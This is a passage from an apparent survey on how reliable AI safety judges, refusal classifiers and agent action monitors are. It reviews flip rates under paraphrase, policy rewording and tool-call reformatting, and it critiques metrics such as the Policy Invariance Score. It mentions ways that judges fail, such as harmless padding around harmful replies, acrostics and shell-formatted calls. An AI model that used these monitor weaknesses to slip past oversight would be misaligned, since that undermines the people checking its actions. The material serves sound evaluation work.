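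Phrase lists also miss refusals in replies with no wrapper. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares several methods of detecting refusals with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. A model trained to recognise refusals matched the human labels on 90.0% of the replies, about as often as the two annotators agreed with each other.

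Even a very small model can judge clear cases well. *DDOR* (2026) uses one with 0.6 billion parameters, which caught all 194 refusals in a sample of 400 replies and raised six false alarms. Partial refusals are harder to judge. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. The study's automatic classifier also did worse on partial refusals, with F1 scores of about 54% on them and 92% overall. The overall score mostly reflects plain refusals, which made up 86% of the sample.

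Researchers also draw the line in different places:

- *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the model declines the central request, openly or implicitly. A reply that attempts the task with warnings is not a refusal, and neither is one reporting that the task is impossible.
- *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) treats "cannot" replies as one of the two main types of refusal, alongside "should not" replies.
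- *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the specifics that someone could act on. A request for clarification is ambiguous.
- *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a five-step scale on which partial compliance, such as incomplete instructions with heavy caveats, already counts as harmful.

One study could therefore count a vague answer to a request for a weapon design as a refusal, while another counts it as a harmful reply. If a refusal classifier changes its verdict between two versions of such an answer, the tester can't call the change an error until someone has written down which definition applies.

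*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) notes that what models say they are doing often differs from what they do, so its scheme for classifying refusals separates the refusal itself from the apologies and explanations around it. A judge can also mistake a hedged answer for a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a small AI judge labelled 218,901 survey answers from 26 models as refusals. A second check flagged 36.5% of them as probably not refusals, typically because the model had hedged at length but still given a rating. Human reviewers confirmed 89% of a sample of these flags.

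These mistakes suggest two tests for refusal classifiers. Adding an apology to a full answer, or an offer of further help to a refusal, should not change the verdict. Both additions leave the original text intact, so they are as easy to check as the wrappers.

### When is refusal the right thing to test for?

A refusal classifier, however accurate, is useful only when the tester should expect a refusal. In specification-based testing, the tester takes what a developer has written about its model and works out which observations would contradict it. Moshood and colleagues took 56 safety claims from the system cards (the reports developers publish with their models) for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They judged that 29 could be tested by sending prompts. A change from refusing to complying would count against only 11 of those.

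One of the other 18 claims is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so finding a case of compliance confirms it. Other claims concern factual accuracy or how supportive a reply is, so a refusal provides little evidence about them. The three researchers who sorted the claims agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), so the boundary isn't sharp.

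The 19 confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims that the available prompts covered. The other 293 of the 312 flagged cases were rejected. In 159 of the flagged cases, the alteration had changed the intent of the request. The reviewers examined the replies in the 135 cases where the intent was intact or unclear, and found 94 in which the model had not really complied and the majority vote of three refusal classifiers had been wrong.

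The classifier made those 94 errors on about 3,400 altered requests, an error rate of under 3%. But there were only 19 genuine failures, or about 0.6%, so the classifier made roughly five errors for every genuine failure.

Faulty variants are also more common among flips. In a random sample of 150 altered requests, 89% had kept their harmful intent, but among the flagged cases only 28% clearly had. An alteration that makes a request harmless gives the model a good reason to comply, so it is far more likely to show up as a flip. The same should hold for safety judges, because a competent judge will change its verdict when a variant's meaning has changed. A tester should therefore inspect the variants that caused flips, since a random sample can contain a much smaller share of faulty ones.

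### Accuracy depends on the kind of reply

Flip rates measured on one set of replies may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the four safety judges averaged below 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. For undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

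The coin-flip comparison covers only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This filter removed nearly all the plain refusals. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on the balanced set because it had flagged every reply in it, and any judge that flags mostly the same replies would score close to that. The result shows that judges are bad at telling real harm from false alarms among suspicious replies, but it doesn't show that they guess on ordinary ones.

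Those are the replies that matter when researchers measure attacks, though. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if a judge flags any of the replies. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability f, and the N tries are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per try, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 tries and almost 100% after 10,000. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

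A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has made such an error. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the confidence of nine safety judges with how often they were right. When the judges graded replies, the average gap between the two ranged from 11 to 28 percentage points, and the judges tended to be too confident. The gap also varied depending on which model had written the reply.

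Unsafe content in some formats gets past almost every judge. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese replies and reports that all seven missed most of the unsafe acrostics, where the first letters of the lines spell out the message. Other failures were limited to single judges. For example, one judge passed a faithful translation of a harmful health claim, apparently because translating is a harmless task.

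### Have judges become steadier since 2025?

Two studies from March 2025 had already found that harmless-looking additions could sway safety judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models a reply and a copy of it that began with an apology, then asked which was safer or whether they tied. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R favoured the plain one by 49. Larger models weren't consistently less affected, and agreement with human labels didn't predict which judges would resist the apology.

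The 97 points can't be compared with a flip rate, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison when two texts are otherwise identical. In a more realistic test, where the replies came from two different models, adding the apology to one model's replies shifted GPT-4 Turbo's results by only 15 points. GPT-4o-mini, which also appears in *Style Over Substance*, had a net preference of 76 points and a shift of 12.

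Eiras and colleagues, whose restyled replies appeared earlier, also put harmless text before and after harmful replies. This raised WildGuard's misses from one of the 50 harmful replies to all 50. The HarmBench judge, which had done badly on the stories, missed no more than before, but a long enough harmless passage at the end raised its misses from 6 to 47.

Later work tested paraphrases instead of additions. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a judge that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The paper tested six small open judges on sets of paraphrases. At least one paraphrase flipped the verdict for less than 1% of the replies a judge had confidently rated safe, and for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. These rates rise with the number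 of paraphrases per reply, since a single flip is enough to count. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some of the flips are probably correct responses to a changed reply.

Stronger models seem fairly consistent under trivial changes. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tests nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers reran identical inputs, added random characters to the instructions, and swapped the order of two arguments. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, even though the researchers had chosen items likely to leave judges unsure.

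Scripted objections changed the same models' verdicts much more often than trivial changes did, in 25% to 71% of cases and mostly for the worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest of the nine models under trivial changes but only the sixth steadiest under sustained pressure. An objection isn't an equivalent variant, because it may contain an argument worth considering. But a reply or transcript can also contain text arguing that it is safe, and a judge's steadiness under stray characters doesn't predict how it will handle such text.

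A judge's verdicts can also stay the same because it ignores changes that should matter. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, a follow-up from Goldfarb-Tarrant's group, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irrelevant background information hardly affected the judges' accuracy, but they also tended to keep their verdicts when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe" in ways that changed the correct answer. They seemed to rely on the idea of safety they had learned in training. Judges can still be sensitive to the wording of their instructions, though. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) shifted measured rates of harmful replies by up to 24 points just by rewording the prompt for the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

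## Does rewording the policy change the verdict on the same transcript?

A judge may be right to change its verdict when its policy is reworded, because the new wording may mean something different. To try to rule this out, Weng and colleagues kept each transcript fixed, rewrote the policy in ways that three people agreed had not changed its meaning, and counted how many verdicts changed.

Weng and colleagues' policy told the judge to return UNSAFE if the agent did any of six things, such as helping with fraud, sharing user data without authorisation, or taking a consequential action that the user hadn't verified. The transcripts came from ASSEBench and R-Judge. GPT-5.4-mini judged 500 of them, Gemini 3 Flash judged 300, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each judged 200. These are all cheaper models, so they later added GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, on 200 transcripts.

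### The rewrites

Another model, GPT-5.4-thinking, wrote the new versions. The table shows how each type of rewrite changes a clause under which the agent "must not share private information without verified authorization".

| Rewrite | Example | Meant to be equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Private information "must not be shared by the agent unless" authorisation has been verified | yes |
| Wording | The agent is "prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent" | yes |
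| Placement of exceptions | Sharing is acceptable once authorisation has been verified; without it, sharing is a violation | yes |
| Strength | The agent "should avoid" sharing without a "reasonable indication of authorization" | nearly |
| Framing | The agent behaves appropriately when it verifies authorisation first; sharing without it indicates unsafe behaviour | nearly |

Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original policy on six points: how binding the policy is, which behaviour it covers, which exceptions it allows, who has to justify the action, which verdict applies in case of doubt, and how serious a risk must be to count. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites in the first three rows, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed. The annotators found all six points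 unchanged in only 30% of the strength and framing rewrites, which suggests they weren't just approving everything.

Still, some of the example rewordings may change the policy's meaning. "Consent" is narrower than "authorization", since a court order can authorise a company to release a customer's address without the customer's consent. The version with the exception first also says that authorised sharing is acceptable, whereas the original only prohibits unauthorised sharing. These differences would rarely affect the verdict, but a different verdict could be justified when they did.

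### How often the verdicts changed

The table gives each judge's noise floor and its excess flip rate for the three equivalent rewrites, in percentage points.

| Judge | Noise floor | Syntax | Wording | Exceptions moved | All three pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
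| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The pooled effect is statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. But Weng and colleagues decided in advance that an excess below 5 points would have little practical importance, and only Gemini's pooled figure is above 5 points.

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The estimates are imprecise. DeepSeek's was 9.1 points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3.2 to 14.6. Weng and colleagues call exception placement the "universal weakness" and give 9.1% as the maximum for any equivalent rewrite. Their results don't quite support either statement, because changing between active and passive voice had a larger effect on Gemini, at 10.4 points.

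GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict slightly less often on the rewrites than on identical reruns. The bias from using a majority verdict as the reference could explain the difference, and could also hide a real effect of a point or two. The result is still the most encouraging in the study, though it comes from one model and 200 transcripts.

The same four cheaper judges also evaluated 150 transcripts from a third benchmark, ATBench, where their pooled excess was lower, between −0.9 and 3.0 points.

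### What subtracting the noise does

GPT-5.4-mini is the second most stable of the four judges before the correction for noise and the most stable after it. Adding the noise floors back to the pooled figures gives flip rates of 8.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 8.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 7.9% for GPT-5.4-mini, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped less often. This contradicts Weng and colleagues' statement that GPT-5.4-mini would appear to be the least stable judge without the correction. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips would probably have happened without any rewording.

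A noisy judge can also seem less sensitive to rewording than it is. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 general-purpose judges, none from OpenAI, on reworded instructions and compared the results with identical reruns. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was run inside an agent framework instead of being called directly, its agreement with itself on a yes-or-no question about facts fell from 100% to 91%. The apparent effect of rewording also fell, from 4.4 points to 1.0, but only because the judge already disagreed with itself more often, which left less agreement for rewording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini, which agrees with itself 93.2% of the time, would meet that threshold.

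They also suggest a better baseline, which is to run both wordings twice. If a judge returns UNSAFE with probability p under one wording and q under the other, subtracting the average of the two noise floors gives an expected excess of

(p + q − 2pq) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (q − p)².

This excess can't be negative, so effects on different transcripts no longer cancel. But it makes moderate effects look small, since a rise in the probability of UNSAFE from 40% to 60% gives an excess of only 4 points.

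Bellibatlu and colleagues' results suggest that the effect isn't peculiar to safety. On the factual question, the closest of their four tasks to a SAFE-or-UNSAFE verdict, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 points. On a five-point rating of a summary's coherence, it lowered agreement by 18.1 points, or 7.4 when they reduced the ratings to high or low. A judge that grades harm on a scale will therefore probably change its verdict more often than one that chooses between two options. They checked the structure of their reworded instructions automatically, but had no independent person confirm that each pair meant the same.

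### When the judge gives no verdict

The judges had to answer in JSON, a structured text format, and Gemini 3 Flash often got the format wrong. Weng and colleagues dropped 55 of its 300 transcripts because its answers in the reruns of the original policy could not be read. The other 245 transcripts, each tested with three equivalent rewrites of the policy, gave 735 comparisons. In 153 of these, the answer under the rewritten policy was malformed.

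Leaving out the 153 malformed answers gives the excess of 7.6 points, and counting them all as flips gives 26.6. The higher figure is a worst case, and it mixes two faults. A program can detect a malformed answer and ask again or pass the transcript to a person, but it can't detect a well-formed verdict that is wrong.

The higher figure also depends on the set-up. Weng and colleagues asked for JSON in the prompt and retried up to twice, but didn't use the settings some providers offer to force valid JSON output. They left these off because they wanted the same conditions for every judge, and Gemini's setting returned ordinary prose without warning. A company that could enforce the format might see far fewer failures.

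### From a strict policy to a lenient one

A judge could pass every test so far by ignoring the policy, so Weng and colleagues also tested a change that should affect the verdict. They wrote a strict version of the policy, under which the judge must return UNSAFE when in doubt, and a lenient one, under which it should lean towards SAFE in borderline cases. For example, sharing user data is unsafe under the strict version unless the user explicitly authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient version, it is unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user didn't authorise the recipient or that the sharing caused significant harm.

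Each judge read 200 ASSEBench transcripts under both versions, some of them clear (the strict and lenient human labels agree) and some ambiguous.

| Judge | Verdicts changed | On clear transcripts | On ambiguous transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
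| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | not reported |

Of the 516 changes, 515 went from UNSAFE under the strict policy to SAFE under the lenient one. The judges clearly noticed the difference.

It is less clear that the judges changed the right number of verdicts. About 70% of the changes by the four cheaper judges were on clear transcripts, where the human labels give no reason for a change. However, *AgentAuditor* (2025), which introduced ASSEBench, reports that annotators applied the strict and lenient standards only to records already marked as ambiguous. All the others kept their original label in both versions. The new policies may also be further apart than the two labelling standards, which would make some changes on clear transcripts correct. Nobody labelled the transcripts under the new policies, so the experiment can confirm the direction of the changes but not how many there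 should have been.

### Can the judges tell real changes from cosmetic ones?

In Weng and colleagues' tests, five judges changed their verdicts far more often when the policy became lenient than when only its wording changed. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength, and cannot tell the two apart". After subtracting the noise floor from both rates, Gemini 3 Flash changed its verdict more than four times as often for the lenient policy as for the rewording. The ratio was about 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 19 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 50 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.6-sol changed 59% of its verdicts for the lenient policy, while its rate for the rewording did not exceed the noise floor.

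The two effects are close only if Gemini's malformed answers count as flips, which gives 26.6 points for rewording compared with 35% for the lenient policy. A more defensible conclusion is that the cheaper judges mostly distinguish real changes from cosmetic ones, but wording still measurably affects most of them.

The near-equivalent rewrites give the claim a little more support. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" changes what a policy requires, yet it produced an excess between −2.5 and 6.1 points, similar to that of rewrites meant to preserve the policy's meaning. The judges may change many verdicts only when a policy contains several signals of leniency at once or an explicit instruction about doubtful cases.

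Other studies suggest that reversing a single rule is a harder test than making the whole policy more lenient. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions, and used a small model to reverse the criterion that a judge was applying to the reply. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the replies written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, since the researchers checked them by hand only informally, but that is unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts.

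Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, designed a test that a judge can't pass by reacting to the rule or the case alone. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and another requires it to keep data for at least 90 days. A company that kept its data for 400 days breaks the first rule but follows the second, and one that kept its data for 30 days does the opposite. Pairing each rule with each company gives a set of four verdicts. The researchers built 200 such sets, and a judge that guessed would get all four verdicts right in 6.25% of them.

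Latent Policy Guard, a small model built to apply written policies, got 1.0% of the sets entirely right. In a related test, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when a permissive counterpart replaced the violated rule, although it cited the position of the relevant rule correctly at least 91% of the time. A general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters got no set entirely right when it had to answer immediately, but got about 74% of a sample of 40 right when it could reason step by step. So a purpose-built guard might do very well on equivalent rewrites because it barely uses the policy. Sadhu and colleagues tested only small judges on these sets, and their result suggests that models that reason first would do much better.

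### Flips on clear transcripts

Weng and colleagues also report that, for each cheaper judge, between 18% and 43% of flips were "unreasonable", meaning they occurred on clear transcripts under equivalent rewrites. Excluding malformed answers, the excess flip rate on clear transcripts was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.5 for Gemini 3 Flash.

They treat 18% to 43% as an upper bound because putting an exception first may draw attention to it, even if the meaning is the same. Without the rewrites that do this, the range is 15% to 34%. Random variation also inflates both ranges.

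In one example from Weng and colleagues, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge returned UNSAFE under the original policy and on all three reruns, but moving an irrelevant exception clause to the front of the policy changed the verdict to SAFE. Weng and colleagues rightly present this as a measurement failure, but SAFE was the correct answer because the agent had refused. The error was in the original verdict, and the example shows that equivalent variants can reveal errors that repeated runs miss.

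In another case, rewording the policy changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. An agent republished health information from a public website, and both human labels were SAFE. DeepSeek-V3.2 also returned SAFE on every run of the original policy and under the syntax rewrite, where it described the agent's work as harmless retrieval. After the wording rewrite, and again after the exception was moved, it returned UNSAFE, with the stated reason that the agent had not checked the copyright terms. Weng and colleagues suggest that certain phrases lead the judge to view a case in a particular way. That is plausible, but a judge's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its verdict.

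### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a single number between 0 and 1:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U]).

E is the pooled excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, with negative values set to zero. R is the share of strict-to-lenient changes in the expected direction, and U is the share of flips that are unreasonable. A perfect judge scores 1.

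R was at least 0.99 for every judge, so it hardly affects the score. U matters far more than E, because it ranges from 18% to 43% while E is mostly below 4%. U accounts for almost nine tenths of the points lost by GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips, so all the points it lost were due to U. It scored 0.54, which is rated "Fragile".

This is a serious weakness, since U is a share of flips and is not adjusted for noise. A judge that flipped once in 1,000 comparisons would have a U of 100% and a score of zero if that flip was on a clear transcript. U also depends on which transcripts the judge read. Half of GPT-5.4-mini's ASSEBench transcripts were clear, compared with two thirds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. If flips fell evenly on all transcripts and all five types of rewrite, U would be 30% for GPT-5.4-mini and 40% for the other two,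 even with no difference in quality between the judges.

Weng and colleagues chose the multiplier of 5 only so that the worst result, Gemini's with malformed answers counted as flips, would land near zero. With it, GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70 and Gemini 0.03, and they report that judges differ "by more than a factor of 20". Without it, the scores would be 0.94 and 0.81. The multiplier doesn't affect the ranking, and GPT-5.4-mini also stayed first under almost all of 2,000 random choices of the three weights.

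Changing the policy affects the ranking. Weng and colleagues wrote a second policy based on ASSEBench's risk categories, had people certify new rewrites, and tested the four cheaper judges on 150 transcripts. They also repeated the original test later.

| Judge | Excess, first policy | Excess, second policy | Score, first policy | Score, first policy repeated | Score, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
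| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 6.1 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.03–0.41 | 0.14–0.43 | 0.45–0.65 |

Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess of the four to the highest, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest excess, but GPT-5.4-mini still outscored it because GPT-5.4-mini had a smaller U.

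Even with the same policy, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48 on the later date, which moved it from "Unreliable" to "Fragile", and Gemini's excess fell from 7.6 points to 3.2. The providers may have updated the models in the meantime. Weng and colleagues recommend reporting the three components, the policy, the model version and the date along with the score. A company choosing a judge would do better to measure the components on its own policy and ignore the total score.

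### Deleting clauses that don't apply

None of the rewrites deletes a clause that the transcript doesn't trigger, which would be the closest match to what Orion does to a program. Weng and colleagues' policy also has little that could be deleted. It has six criteria, and the one on failing to refuse any clearly unethical request overlaps with those on illegal activity, fraud and harm. But if the agent never handled user data, a tester could probably delete the criterion about sharing it. Longer policies have more clauses to delete, and deleting whole clauses from them may also take less work to check than rewording them. Weng and colleagues note that certifying rewrites takes more work as the policy gets longer, and that they can't say how their results apply to policies with hundreds of clauses.

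Their nearest experiment adds irrelevant text instead of deleting it. They inserted details such as a version number and a review date into the policy, and each of the four cheaper judges changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of its verdicts. These rates include noise, which could explain much of the 10.5% for GPT-5.4-mini. But noise can't easily explain why, across the four judges, 35 verdicts moved from SAFE to UNSAFE and only 8 moved the other way. Official-looking details seem to make the judges slightly stricter.

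Background text can also help a judge. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) reports that an AI content moderator became more accurate on average as its policy gained facts and examples. A deleted clause might have helped the judge interpret another one, so the verdict could flip because the remaining policy is less clear. A tester can reduce this risk by deleting only clauses that share no terms with the rest of the policy.

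SafePyramid, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, already contains most of what a pruning test needs. It lets a model either read the whole policy and list the violated rules, or judge one rule at a time, an option added for guard models that can't produce a list. For rules that don't depend on each other, judging one rule alone is the same as deleting all the others, so both methods should give the same verdict on that rule. Any excess disagreement would show how much the other clauses distract or help the judge, and the tester wouldn't need to know which verdict was right.

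## Does a monitor's verdict survive when the same tool call is written differently?

A tool call is easier to rewrite safely than a policy is. It consists of a tool's name and some values, so a program can convert it to another format and check the result.

Action monitors need this kind of test because the tool calls they check in practice are formatted differently from those in most benchmarks. Researchers mostly train and test monitors on JSON calls, which put the tool's name and each value in separate labelled fields. Coding agents, however, do much of their work through one or two general tools that run any Python code or shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), so the monitor has to infer what the agent is about to do from a string of text.

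The monitor in Claude Code mostly handles this second kind of action. Anthropic lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project skip the monitor, but sends it shell commands and other actions that could do real damage. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain shell commands run without approval. When the monitor is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules so the commands still reach it.

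Anthropic instructs the monitor to judge an action's real-world impact rather than the command's surface text. For example, if an agent writes a script to a file and then runs the file, the monitor should judge the script. *ToolRosetta* tests other monitors on a much simpler task, giving the same verdict when the same call appears in a different format.

### One call in three formats

Demirkiran and Ernstberger started from TS-Bench, a benchmark built from recorded agent runs (Mou, Xue and colleagues, *ToolSafe*, 2026). Each item covers a single step and contains the user's request, the run so far, the available tools, the agent's next action and a label for that action.

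In one harmless step, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent on a friend's New Year's gift, and the agent requests the ten most recent transactions. Under ToolRosetta's rules, this call has the following forms:

| Form | Tool | Input |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | `get_most_recent_transactions` | `{"n": 10}` |
| Python | `execute_python` | `{"code": "get_most_recent_transactions(n=10)"}` |
| Shell | `execute_bash` | `{"command": "get_most_recent_transactions --n 10"}` |

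Ordinary code writes the Python and shell forms of each tool call, and a parser checks them by recovering the original call. Demirkiran and Ernstberger left out 418 of the 7,182 steps because the values in those steps were not in readable JSON. All the other steps passed the check. The request, the earlier steps and the agent's stated reasoning stay the same.

The correct verdict should stay the same too, unless the policy restricts shell use. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) proposes that an agent's action should do what the user intended, stay within the agent's authority and be free of an attacker's control. None of these conditions depends on the format of the call. The general-purpose monitors in the experiment used instructions from Mou and colleagues to judge whether the request is malicious, whether a third party has attacked the agent, and how harmful the action is. These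 instructions don't prohibit shell commands.

The main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo (868 harmless, 352 dangerous) and 718 from AgentHarm (206 harmless). The danger comes from hidden instructions in AgentDojo and from the user's own request in AgentHarm.

### What the monitors did

Demirkiran and Ernstberger report results for eleven monitors that use ten different models. Gemini 3.8 Flash appears twice, once with the user's request withheld. Five of the models are small and trained specifically to monitor agents, and the other five are general-purpose. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points.

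| Monitor | False-positive rate, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron (specialised) | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG (specialised) | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent (specialised) | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard (specialised) | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard (specialised) | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
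| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised monitors blocked far more harmless actions when the tool calls were written in shell form. Their false-positive rates rose to about 29% for TS-Guard, 63% for Safiron, 67% for ShieldAgent and 93% for AgentDoG, which would block nearly every harmless action a coding agent tried to take.

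The general-purpose models were mostly robust to the rewritten calls. Demirkiran and Ernstberger class Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 as frontier models, although both companies have stronger ones as of December 2026. Neither model's recall or false-positive rate changed by more than 3.4 percentage points on either benchmark. The largest change was in Gemini's false-positive rate on AgentHarm, where it blocked a net seven more of the 206 harmless steps. On AgentDojo, none of Gemini's 1,220 verdicts changed under either form. It caught 98% of the dangerous steps there and blocked only 1% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts didn't stay the same simply because it gave every step the same one.

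Nemotron's false-positive rate on AgentHarm fell by 5.8 points when tool calls were written in shell form, while its recall barely changed. This made it more accurate on these steps, although the paper describes it as more permissive.

StepGuard's error rates also stayed nearly the same, even though the shell form flipped 10.5% of its verdicts on AgentHarm. The flips went in both directions, so the errors roughly balanced out. The placebo, which added an unused Python tool to the agent's list, flipped about 7% of StepGuard's verdicts, so it would account for about two thirds of the flips seen under the shell form.

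### More caution or worse judgement?

TS-Guard's failure is the most informative because it was the most accurate of eight models on the AgentDojo steps in Mou and colleagues' own tests. They trained it on single steps with JSON calls.

Under the shell form, TS-Guard's false-positive rate on AgentDojo rose from 7.8% to 29%. It blocked 196 of the 868 harmless steps that it had previously allowed, and allowed about a dozen that it had previously blocked. Its recall rose from about 88% to 95%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless steps allowed:

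- JSON: (88.4% + 92.2%) ÷ 2 = 90.3%
- Shell: (95.0% + 71.0%) ÷ 2 = 83.0%, or 82.9% before rounding the inputs.

The shell form made TS-Guard block about eight more harmless steps for each additional dangerous one it caught. The share of blocked steps that were dangerous fell from 82% to 57%.

Part of this could be because the monitor became more cautious. Suppose a monitor gives each step a suspicion score and blocks every step above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes it block more dangerous steps and more harmless ones, even though the scores are as good as before. Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue that TS-Guard lost discrimination, the ability to tell dangerous steps from harmless ones, and their evidence is that its recall and false positives both rose. But a lower threshold would also raise both, and it can reduce balanced accuracy too.

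A standard calculation from signal detection theory gives better support for their conclusion. It assumes that the scores of harmless and dangerous steps follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

D = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. Changing the threshold leaves D the same. For TS-Guard, D fell from about 2.6 to 2.2. If only the threshold had moved, TS-Guard could have reached 95% recall with a false-positive rate of about 17%, but the actual rate was 29%. On this estimate, TS-Guard became more cautious, which explains a little under half of the increase in false positives, and also became worse at telling harmless steps from dangerous ones. The exact split depends on the assumption about the curves.

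The effect was even larger on ASB, another part of TS-Bench, although Mou and colleagues had trained TS-Guard partly on other runs from the same source. Under the shell form, its false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points, while its recall, already 97%, rose by only 1.5 points. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard fell from fifth to last among eight monitors ranked by balanced accuracy when the calls were in shell form. Someone who uses JSON scores to choose a monitor for a coding agent could therefore choose a poor one.

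Users would easily notice false alarms on this scale. Claude Code, for example, stops an agent and asks the user to step in after 20 blocked actions in a session. With TS-Guard as the monitor, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 260 JSON calls on average, but only about 70 shell commands.

### Why might the shell form cause more trouble?

TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose four times as much under the shell form as under the Python form, although both put the call inside a string. This suggests that the increase isn't only due to TS-Guard being trained on JSON and not on other formats.

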